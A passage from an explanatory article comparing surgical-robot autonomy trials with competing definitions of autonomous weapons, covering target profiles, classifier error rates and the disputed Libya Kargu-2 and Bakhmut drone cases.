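Later experiments have tackled some of the difficulties that the experiments on pig organs avoided. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with the da Vinci in 2025, but most keyhole surgery still uses hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody records. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached small sensors to such instruments and recorded surgeons removing the appendix from live rabbits. They trained a robot on 849 recordings from four rabbits, then had it operate on four others with an instrument that cuts tissue using electric current.

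The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it took between 15 and 34 seconds to grasp the appendix, lift it and cut it, and the surgeon didn't touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, one of the robot's arms started from a bad position. The controller stopped the robot before it could do anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

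The surgeon had more to do than in the gallbladder experiment. They placed the instruments, could take control at any moment, and pressed a key to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached. The team had built software to recognise the stage, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6 percent of the time. Yee and colleagues therefore don't describe the robot as fully autonomous. It had less autonomy than the Johns Hopkins robot, though it performed a harder task and did so in a living body.

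Mistakes in cancer surgery can also be hard for a supervisor to see. A surgeon removing a kidney tumour tries to take a thin layer of healthy tissue with it to avoid leaving cancer behind. As the cut goes deeper, that layer hides the tumour. If the surgeon or the robot accidentally cuts into the tumour, nobody may know until a laboratory examines the tissue hours or days later.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that estimates where a tumour is hidden in a kidney. Its camera measures the kidney's visible surface, and software trained in simulation infers the shape of what lies underneath. The robot updates its plan as the tissue moves and changes shape, and a person checks each new plan. It removed eight tumours from artificial kidneys modelled on patients' scans, making 77 cuts without cutting into a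 tumour. The team aimed for a 6-millimetre layer of healthy tissue around each tumour, and the average error was 1.6 millimetres.

Surgeons leave some cancer at the edge in about 5.5 percent of these operations on patients. Eight clean results can't show that the robot is better, since a surgeon with that rate would have about a 64 percent chance of achieving the same. More importantly, a supervisor can't correct an error that nobody can see. Checking the plan beforehand may therefore protect the patient more than being ready to take over, whereas the levels of driving automation put more weight on readiness to take over.

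How advanced a robot looks is a poor guide to its level of autonomy. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), two humanoid robots helped remove gallbladders from live pigs. A surgeon at a console controlled their movements, so they were at level 1. The Johns Hopkins robot had clipped the tubes by itself, but here people did it with ordinary hand-held instruments because no suitable clipping tool would fit the robots.

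### When stopping is safe

Both scales grade who is responsible for a task under certain conditions. They differ most in what happens when the machine can't continue. A driverless taxi can usually pull over and let its passengers wait for help. A surgical robot that freezes may leave a patient bleeding with an unfinished operation, which is why the fourth rabbit's safety depended on a surgeon standing by.

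This makes level 4 harder to achieve in surgery than on the road. Lee and colleagues' definition leaves a difficulty unresolved, because a level 4 robot may ask the surgeon to step in when it is too uncertain to continue safely, but must also be able to finish the operation if the surgeon doesn't. Until a robot can do both, a hospital needs a surgeon nearby who can take over, and a surgeon who rarely operates may be out of practice.

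The radar-hunting Harpy, a weapon, closely fits the description of a level 4 taxi, because it works within a set area and needs nobody to take over. But a taxi or surgical robot that kills someone has failed, whoever was responsible for controlling it, so its designers can judge it by counting injuries and aim for none. A weapon that destroys a radar and kills the radar's operators has done what its designers intended. The levels for cars and surgical robots do not cover whether a machine chose the right target, because those machines are not supposed to harm anyone.

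## Classing weapons by who selects and attacks the target

Governments and campaigners usually class a weapon by whether a person or the machine selects and attacks the target. By 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross was calling selection and attack the "critical functions". A weapon that can perform both without a person is an autonomous weapon system. This classification doesn't depend on whether the weapon also takes off or navigates by itself.

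### Why weapons don't get a numbered level

Few people mind if a loitering munition flies itself. A single autonomy level for the whole weapon would combine flying with choosing whom to attack, and an average can hide who makes that choice, as it did for the two invented drones that both scored 5. Classing weapons only by who performs the critical functions, selecting and attacking targets, avoids this problem.

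The law of war provides another reason to single out the choice of target. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that this duty applies to the particular object under attack. Rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the attacker must still verify that the vehicle being attacked is one. A person who picks the vehicle can check it before firing, but nobody can check it beforehand if the weapon picks it after launch, because nobody yet knows which vehicle it will be.

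This classification leaves out software that only advises. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that a draft of the international text on autonomous weapons did not cover AI systems that help people choose targets, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Ukraine's Avengers system could contribute to thousands of attacks without counting as an autonomous weapon, because a person makes each selection, even if they look only briefly.

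### The main definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three classes. An **autonomous** weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An **operator-supervised** weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A **semi-autonomous** weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

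A semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A stop button does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, because the weapon attacks if nobody presses the button, as at level 6 of the ten-step scale.

The 2012 edition of the directive referred to a "human operator". The Pentagon dropped "human" in 2023 but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, it also defined an operator as a person, so the change made little difference. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A bill in the U.S. Congress would put nearly the same definition of a semi-autonomous weapon into law, with "human" restored.

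Under the Red Cross's simpler definition, an autonomous weapon selects targets and uses force against them without human intervention. Arab48's *128 دولة تتوافق على خطوة لتنظيم الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026) summarises the accompanying explanation that the user only activates the weapon, which then compares what its sensors detect with a set of target characteristics, called the target profile. The user knows the profile but not which object will match it or when.

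The third definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons states consider indiscriminate or needlessly injurious. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the convention has 128 member states, and the report does not bind them.

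Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without its operator's intervention and "in a way that results in loss of life".

### Identifying and selecting

States argued for two years about the word "identify" in the definition. The group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December. Identifying a target means establishing what it is, and selecting it means choosing it to attack. Because the definition joins its verbs with "and", a weapon must identify, select and attack a target by itself to qualify, so each added verb could exclude some weapons.

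People always do some of the identifying in advance when they choose the kind of target, build the profile and set how close a match has to be. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its weapon doesn't identify anything by itself. Sari wanted the group to drop "identify" again and treat it as part of selecting. The group instead kept all three verbs and blocked the manufacturer's argument with the first sentence of subparagraph A, under which a weapon still qualifies if people have decided on a set of potential targets or their characteristics.

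Several delegations asked what "specific group of targets" meant in the second sentence of the subparagraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, answered that it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members of it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon makes the same distinction in its directive, where a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a particular model of tank is not.

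Targets can cross that line during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, but it is unclear whether the original human choice still covers those tanks.

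A sensible test would be whether the drones can tell those tanks from others of the same model. If they can't, they will attack any matching tank in the area, which amounts to selecting from a class. By that test, the weapon would be semi-autonomous at launch and autonomous by the time it reached the scattered tanks.

### Engaging and killing

Engaging a target means attacking it. The Pentagon's directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, including "non-kinetic" force, which doesn't work by impact or explosion. The Red Cross refers to force in general. The 2026 text covers only attacks that result in loss of life. The main sentence of an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), did not include this condition.

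Under that condition, a weapon that could only injure people would fall outside the 2026 definition, which therefore seems much narrower than the Red Cross's. But in den Bosch told the group that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. States had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose. A weapon built to destroy radars is therefore covered if the explosion can kill the people operating them.

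The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that calling a weapon lethal whenever it can kill is far too broad. A system that shoots only at objects can still kill when debris falls on a town. They are right that this definition excludes very little, because nearly all weapons can kill. But defining lethality by purpose would be worse. A manufacturer could then describe a drone that attacks lorries as non-lethal because its target is the lorry, even with a driver inside.

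The phrase "operating together" could widen the definition further. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its other components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a military network, a sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third machine may fire. The next attack may involve a different combination. A component could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute, and a state might then have to put it through the legal review for new weapons. States are unlikely to review weather stations on this basis, but a surveillance radar that feeds several launchers is a harder case.

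The chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and Türkiye stated for the record that it was descriptive and did not settle future understandings. Austria complained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the report at the last minute. States that agreed on the paragraph's wording in September may therefore still disagree about what it covers.

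### Four weapons under three definitions

| Weapon | Pentagon | Red Cross | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Fits the wording, but the directive excludes mines | Autonomous | Depends on what "identify" means |
| Missile-defence gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Probably covered |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered |
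| Loitering munition that finds its own target | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |

A landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. If responding to a preset weight counts as identifying and selecting a target, a mine meets the 2026 text's requirements. If identifying means telling one kind of object from another, it doesn't, because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child. Lundgren and Wood accept that mines count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's and the Red Cross's definitions. But the Pentagon excludes mines from its directive, and separate treaties already restrict them.

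The **missile-defence gun** shoots at incoming missiles, which have nobody aboard. Under the Pentagon's and the Red Cross's definitions, it is autonomous because it selects targets and fires without approval, even though a sailor can stop it. Under the 2026 text, its classification depends on whether it can kill. It could hit a crewed aircraft by mistake, and its falling shells could hit people, so the chair's reading probably includes it. A state that judged the gun by its purpose would say it is not a lethal weapon.

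All three definitions exclude the **homing missile**, because a person chose the target and the missile only has to reach it. Missiles that start looking for the target after launch are harder to class. The Pentagon still calls them semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. That is plausible when the target is a lone warship in the open ocean, but if the crew fires the same missile into a busy strait, it may find a ferry first. The class therefore depends on the crew's tactics as well as the missile's design.

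The **loitering munition** in the table is one that finds a radar to attack on its own, like the Harpy. All three definitions include this kind, but they all exclude a loitering munition that sends video to an operator and can attack only what the operator selects.

### Weapons that could act alone but don't

The definitions differ over weapons that can attack alone but whose operators always make the final decision. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop". But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on each target.

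The Pentagon classes weapons partly by their intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. If the armed forces also intend to use it in an autonomous mode, they have to treat it as autonomous. If they never intend to, the Altius could count as semi-autonomous even though it might be able to operate autonomously. Under the 2026 text, however, it would be a lethal autonomous weapon if it could complete an attack alone, no matter how many attacks an operator had approved.

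One advantage of the capability test is that a state can't escape it by promising to keep a person involved. But the test doesn't distinguish an army that always requires approval from one that never does, and that difference matters a great deal to anyone in the target area. "Capable" is also ambiguous when a weapon runs on software. A drone may need only an update or a changed setting before it can attack without approval, and it is unclear under the characterisation whether such a drone is already capable.

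### Asking for more than selection and attack

Some definitions require an autonomous weapon to do more than select and attack targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A commander might tell such a system to protect a convoy, and it would have to work out what that required. The Harpy only compares radar signals with a stored library, so it would not have been autonomous under the British definition. The ministry replaced the doctrine in 2022, and its new definition is less strict but still narrower than the Pentagon's.

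The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* quotes an even stricter proposal, which required a weapon to learn by itself and expand its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". No existing weapon does this, and few armies would want such a weapon.

Taddeo and Blanchard published a more careful definition in 2022. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that meets several conditions:

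- It can change its own internal states to reach a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent directly intervening.
- Its users deploy it to exert kinetic force on an object or a person.
- It can identify, select or attack the target without another agent intervening.

They add that the weapon may be able to change its own "transition rules". An internal state might be "searching" or "attacking", and a transition rule determines when the weapon moves from one to the other. For example, a munition changes state when it detects a radar and starts its dive, and it would change a rule if it learned during the flight to dive at a fainter signal. They define a lethal autonomous weapon as one whose goal is to use force against people.

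Lundgren and Wood treat this definition as the leading example of a "demanding" view, but it is not narrower in every respect. Its third condition joins its verbs with "or", where the Pentagon and the 2026 text use "and". Taddeo and Blanchard also allow for a human in the loop. A homing missile that pursues a target a person has chosen changes its own states and attacks without further help, so it could be autonomous under their definition, although it is only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's.

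### Lundgren and Wood's criticisms

Lundgren and Wood make three objections to the definition that the Pentagon and the Red Cross share, which they call the "standard" view. First, read literally, it includes living things, such as soldiers, who select and engage targets, and the bats that American researchers tried to turn into carriers for small incendiary bombs during the Second World War. Second, it refers to what a weapon "can" do, so a weapon that has broken down might temporarily fall outside the rules. Third, it covers too much, perhaps even a chatbot that picks foreign civilians online and "engages" them with propaganda.

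Adding the word "machine" easily fixes the first objection, and negotiators are unlikely to have been confused about soldiers. The second matters more, because an owner could claim that a captured or inspected weapon was not working at the time. The third depends on a double meaning of "engage", which in military usage means to attack. But the standard view does put very different machines in one class. A gun that protects a ship from missiles and a drone that hunts people raise few of the same questions.

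They also object to Taddeo and Blanchard's use of the word "agent", which in law and ethics means someone who can take responsibility, something no machine can do. They add that requiring kinetic force excludes cyberattacks and jamming. If the definition also depends on the purpose of a deployment, an armed drone stops being an autonomous weapon during a reconnaissance flight, even if its controllers can order it to attack halfway through. The last criticism is the strongest, and it supports the GGE's decision to ignore purpose.

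Lundgren and Wood's main objection to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is that it isn't neutral. They argue that a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field would be impossible to test properly beforehand, so using it would be illegal, and a debate that started from this definition could only end in a ban. That seems unfair to the definition as written. Taddeo and Blanchard write that an autonomous weapon "may" be able to change its rules, so a weapon that can't do so still qualifies, and merely changing state is something any guided missile does. Lundgren and Wood make a stronger point when they note that Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of autonomous weapons assume that the weapons learn in use.

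### A definition with blanks to fill in

Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition that people can make more specific. An autonomous weapon system is a machine-based weapon that, if it is working properly and once someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". Anyone discussing a particular kind of weapon then adds four details:

- the level of autonomy
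- the functions it applies to, such as finding, tracking or engaging a target
- whether the weapon attacks people or objects
- whether its designers meant it to be lethal

Writers can add further details, such as whether the weapon moves or works in a swarm.

The Harpy would then be an anti-materiel weapon that finds, selects and engages radars by itself. An anti-personnel mine would be a weapon against people that does little except engage. Both would still be autonomous weapons in the base sense, but their descriptions would distinguish them. This would improve discussion, because two people who disagree about "autonomous weapons" would often discover that one had ship defences in mind and the other drones that hunt soldiers.

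When writers disagree about how to classify a weapon, however, the scheme mostly shifts the disagreement to the choice of scale and the definitions of the functions. Lundgren and Wood don't say which scale the level should come from, so two writers could both put the Harpy at "level 4" and mean different things. Without definitions, listing functions also doesn't settle whether the drones searching for scattered tanks select their targets.

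Lethality is the weakest of the four. Lundgren and Wood admit that it depends as much on use as on design, since a hammer can kill and a bomb dropped on an empty bridge may kill nobody. But they still ask whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal, which is close to the purpose test that the GGE declined to adopt. The Harpy's makers could say that it was designed to destroy radars. Whether a weapon targets people or objects is more useful, because an inspector can check whether its target profile is based on, for example, radar signals or the outline of a human body.

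Specifying details separately lets legislators write a narrower rule, such as a ban on weapons that select people, while acknowledging that other autonomous weapons exist. Which weapons to ban remains a political choice, and a government could still define a category to cover only weapons it doesn't own. But under the base definition, it would have to admit to having autonomous weapons and claim only that none are of that kind, which is easier to check than a claim to have none at all.

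### What depends on the definition

A broad definition of "autonomous weapon" covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades, including the Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, and mines, which are far older. It also covers the guns that protect ships from missiles, and few navies would accept a ban that took those away. Supporters of a broad definition therefore usually want different rules for different weapons within it. The Red Cross recommends banning those that are unpredictable or target people, and restricting the rest. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for new international rules, also urged states to keep the definition broad so that a treaty would address the dangers of increasing autonomy.

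A narrow definition lets a state oppose autonomous weapons without giving anything up. In the same doctrine that required an understanding of "higher-level intent", the British ministry said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Almost no machine could have met that standard in 2017, so the UK gave up nothing by saying this. Lundgren and Wood think the definition was designed to make the statement possible, but they offer no direct evidence of the motive.

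The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, gives a broad-sounding description of lethal autonomous weapons as ones that independently identify a target and destroy it without manual control. It then says they are "not yet in widespread development", which is hard to reconcile with its own description, since that description fits the Harpy.

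Treating autonomous weapons as a future technology also limits the evidence. The Strategist's *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems* argues that people can then discuss only possible harms and benefits, whereas existing weapons with limited autonomy provide some experience to generalise from. A broad definition makes that experience relevant, including any accidents with missile-defence guns and everything known about mines.

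The wording also matters in commercial contracts. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that kept the Pentagon from using its models in "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's directive doesn't define that phrase, which could mean every weapon the directive calls autonomous, including those with a supervisor, or only those that nobody can stop. A contract would leave less room for argument if it specified the function, for example by ruling out the selection of human targets without an operator's approval.

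## How a weapon attacks without an operator's decision

When a weapon attacks without an operator's decision, people have already chosen where to send it, when to switch it on and what kind of object it should attack, but not the particular object it hits.

### Six steps of an attack

Military planners commonly divide an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army is hunting a lorry that carries a rocket launcher. Finding it means noticing a possible target, such as a long vehicle at the edge of a wood. Fixing it means establishing what it is and exactly where, and tracking it means following it when it drives off. In the "target" step, someone decides whether to attack it and with which weapon. Engaging it means carrying out the attack, and assessing means checking the result. According to Outlook India (2026),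 Ukraine's defence ministry uses AI to help its operators get through these steps faster.

A machine can perform any of these steps. Weapons differ in which decision a person makes last.

| Weapon | Last human decision | What the machine does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Steering into the target or firing at it | Carries out the command |
| Cruise missile | Launching it at a chosen building | Flies there and hits the building |
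| Drone with terminal guidance | Marking a target on the video | Tracks the target and steers into it |
| Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Switching on that mode | Performs all six steps unless someone stops it |
| Harpy | Launching it towards an area | Finds, selects and attacks a radar |
| Drone that chooses its own target | Launching it with an area and a target profile | Finds, selects and attacks whatever matches |

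A long delay between the last human decision and the explosion doesn't mean that the machine chose the target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) describes fighter pilots on missions where others have chosen the targets and programmed their coordinates in advance. The pilots check the coordinates and drop the bombs. A cruise missile may fly far after launch, but its users have chosen a particular target. A Harpy's users choose only an area and a kind of target, even if the weapon finds a radar within a minute.

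A munition that destroys itself in the attack can't assess the result. Someone has to look afterwards, and may find only wreckage and bodies.

### Guns that fire at incoming missiles

The Phalanx is a gun that defends ships against aircraft and missiles at close range. The US Navy, as quoted by Saxon, says the gun can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then judge whether the target has been destroyed. The crew decides when to turn on the automatic mode and can turn it off.

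Everything is automated because there is so little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that first appears 6 kilometres from a ship will hit it in 20 seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice the missile, rule out a friendly aircraft and give the order to fire, and the gun would still need time to shoot.

Such a gun's targets are also fairly easy to recognize, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed. Even so, people have died in accidents involving two larger air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Saxon cites an estimate by Horowitz and Scharre that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire by themselves under human supervision.

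Saxon also counts border defences in South Korea and Israel, which can detect approaching people with sensors and respond with lethal force. The argument from speed is much weaker there. Someone walking towards a fence from 100 metres away takes more than a minute to reach it, which usually gives a guard time to look at the picture and decide whether to fire.

### Waiting for a radar

The Harpy can circle over an area for up to nine hours, according to a 2021 article by James Vincent reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Radar crews often switch off their equipment because its signal gives away their position. A missile that arrives while the radar is off may have nothing to home in on, but the Harpy can wait until the crew switches it back on.

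The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, has described the weapon inconsistently. In June 2015, the company told Saxon that a person was always in the loop when its systems acquired targets, and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. But its promotional material described the Harpy as loitering for many hours while "detecting and attacking emitting targets". The company may have had newer models in mind when it answered Saxon. Otherwise the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Independent writers describe the weapon as the promotional material does.

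### Steering onto a target that a person chose

Jamming can cut a drone operator's video just before impact. Terminal guidance lets the drone continue the attack without that video link. The operator marks a target while the picture is still clear, and software then follows the target through the drone's camera and steers into it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only for this final stage of an attack.

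In Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described drones that can lock onto a target, track it and steer themselves over the last few metres. This makes the operator's job easier. Polozhukhno's unit doesn't use drones that select targets without an operator.

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and the drone's software tracks it. The software can follow an object without identifying it, so if the operator mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army lorry, the drone will hit the farmer's lorry. If the radio link has failed, the operator also can't call off the attack when a bus pulls up beside the target.

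Ukraine divides the work between person and machine differently in some of its defences against drones. In June 2026 the defence ministry announced interceptors that do much of the interception themselves once an operator has selected the incoming drone and ordered the attack, Outlook India reports. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). His battery would search for targets itself and a person would approve the result, whereas terminal guidance finishes an attack on a target that a person has already found.

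### Target profiles

A target profile is only "a generalized approximation of a type of target", according to a 2021 Red Cross statement that Rešlová reprints. It may use features such as heat, shape, speed or movement.

A landmine's target profile may be only a minimum weight. A missile-defence gun can respond to a fast object approaching its ship, and the Harpy responds to certain radar signals. Engineers can write these profiles down so that an inspector can read them.

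A camera drone that uses machine learning works differently. Its developers show the software many labelled images, and it adjusts itself until it can, for example, tell tanks from other vehicles. Nobody writes out the resulting profile, and it may include features the developers never intended. If most of the tanks in the training images stood in snow, the software may have partly learned to recognise snow.

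Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher whom Vincent interviewed, said that how a weapon identifies its targets matters. A child walking down a street isn't carrying a powerful radar for a radar-seeking weapon to target, but image software might mistake the child for a soldier. He cited a study in which altering a single pixel changed what such software recognised, though he said it was an open question how often comparable errors happen in use.

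Even an object that matches the profile perfectly may not be a lawful target. A tank whose crew is surrendering has the same shape as one about to fire, and a wounded soldier may give off the same heat as a healthy one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that developers train the software on a category, never on the actual object it will attack.

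### Limits on area, time and target type

A commander can make up for a crude profile by limiting where and when the weapon may use it. In 2021 the Red Cross thought most armed forces were already doing this, mainly using autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, under close supervision and in areas without civilians. It worried that armies wanted to use them over larger areas, for longer, in cities and with less supervision. It recommended rules on each of these points, including a limit on the number of attacks.

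The commander needs to know who is anywhere in the area a weapon can search, and that area grows with the square of the search radius. A drone allowed to search within 2 kilometres of a point covers about 13 square kilometres. Extending the radius to 10 kilometres increases the area to about 314 square kilometres, 25 times as much.

A time limit keeps a commander's knowledge of the target area from going out of date. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can arrive from 25 kilometres away within half an hour. If a commander checks that an area is empty and then launches a Harpy, the check is of little value by the ninth hour.

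Limiting the **target type** helps most when the objects are military by nature, such as tanks and air-defence radars. A fuel tank or a lorry is military only if an army uses it or plans to, and a camera often can't show that.

A drone can obey a boundary on a map only if it knows where it is, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as radio links. Drones can instead navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, but that may fail too. Battery life is a more reliable limit, because an empty battery stops a small drone whether or not its software works.

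### When half the detections are wrong

Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone searches an area containing 500 objects, 10 of them military. Its classifier, the software that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, recognises 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 490 as targets.

- Correct detections: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Wrong detections: 490 × 0.02 = 9.8, or about 10

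Slightly more than half of the objects the classifier flags are not military, although it is right about 98 percent of the time, because there are 49 times as many other objects as military ones. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly help, since it would add only one correct detection. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would leave about one wrong detection for every nine correct ones.

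How often detections are wrong depends on the surroundings as well as the software. If 250 of the 500 objects were military, the original classifier would produce 225 correct detections and 5 wrong ones. If only one were military, about 11 in 12 detections would be wrong. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without a description of where the weapon will search.

Searching for longer has a similar effect. If the drone checks every object three times and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 29 objects at least once. Attacking only the objects it flags all three times would remove nearly all the wrong detections and still leave about seven of the ten military objects. In practice, repeated checks would help less than this because the errors wouldn't be independent. A tractor that looks like a tank in one image will probably look like a tank in the next.

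The example doesn't show that real autonomous weapons are wrong half the time. None of the accounts of the Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia attacks gives a measured error rate. A wrong detection may be a rock or a burnt-out tank rather than a family car, and a single-use drone attacks only one of the 19 objects it might flag. A human operator scanning the same 500 objects would also make mistakes, possibly more. To compare the operator with the weapon, testers would have to give both the same images from the same kind of place.

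### Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored violations of an arms embargo. It described a March 2020 offensive in which forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. A person can fly it or let it steer itself using its camera. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

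Newspapers reported this as possibly the first time that robots had hunted people on their own. But a drone that doesn't require a link may still have one, and the word "or" makes it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Vincent took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops, but in the report the phrase directly follows a mention of the troops' Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and appears to describe the loss of those systems.

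The panel published little evidence on how the drones worked. It dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, and its annex on the drone consists of an infographic. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, on the French military blog Theatrum Belli, pointed out that war and the pandemic had forced the panel to work mostly at a distance, from testimony and social media. It argued that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, one can hardly establish that they were flying without an operator.

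*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, raised another possibility, that the Kargu-2 only locked onto targets and tracked them, much as a heat-seeking missile does. Observers on the ground couldn't have told which mode the drone was in, because it looks the same in both.

The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Turkish military sources said in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) that the drones flew to the target area by themselves and that operators on the ground then decided on each strike. However, STM had earlier advertised machine learning that could deal with targets including people. Both the advertising and the denials,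 which came from parties with an interest in the matter, are weak evidence.

Kallenborn thought the panel's wording heavily implied autonomous attacks. Jack McDonald, a specialist in war studies at King's College London, thought only that the Kargu-2 could have attacked that way. He noted that missiles and howitzers were also in use, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is safer, because the panel's report is good evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya but doesn't establish that one of them selected a target there.

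### Bakhmut, about 2024

The claim about Bakhmut is more specific and comes from someone on the side that launched the drones. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported that a Ukrainian unit had tested such drones about two years earlier. Kokhanovskyy, whose company supplied the technology, described the test at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

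Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode" and searched for targets to attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the operators had no connection to the drones and received no video. The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and Kokhanovskyy summarised the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

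The deaths are therefore inferred from what the piloted drones found. No recording shows the quadcopters hitting anyone, and Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself, as HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports. The test took place near an active front, so artillery or another drone could have killed the soldiers, and the truck might already have been wrecked. Images of the same place taken just before the test would make those explanations much less likely, but none of the accounts mentions any.

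Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule that a person must confirm the target. *Line Crossed?* reported that he had "confirmed" the killings, which is too strong a word for a supplier's second-hand account. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako in Small Wars Journal, more carefully calls the account a claim that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed. But Kokhanovskyy's account is more believable than an advertisement, because it embarrasses his government and describes a single test that nobody repeated. The test probably took place, but the deaths remain uncertain.

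Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they saw in the chosen area. If his description is accurate, they had hardly any limit on target type, and the commander's knowledge of who was there was almost the only protection for a civilian or a wounded soldier.

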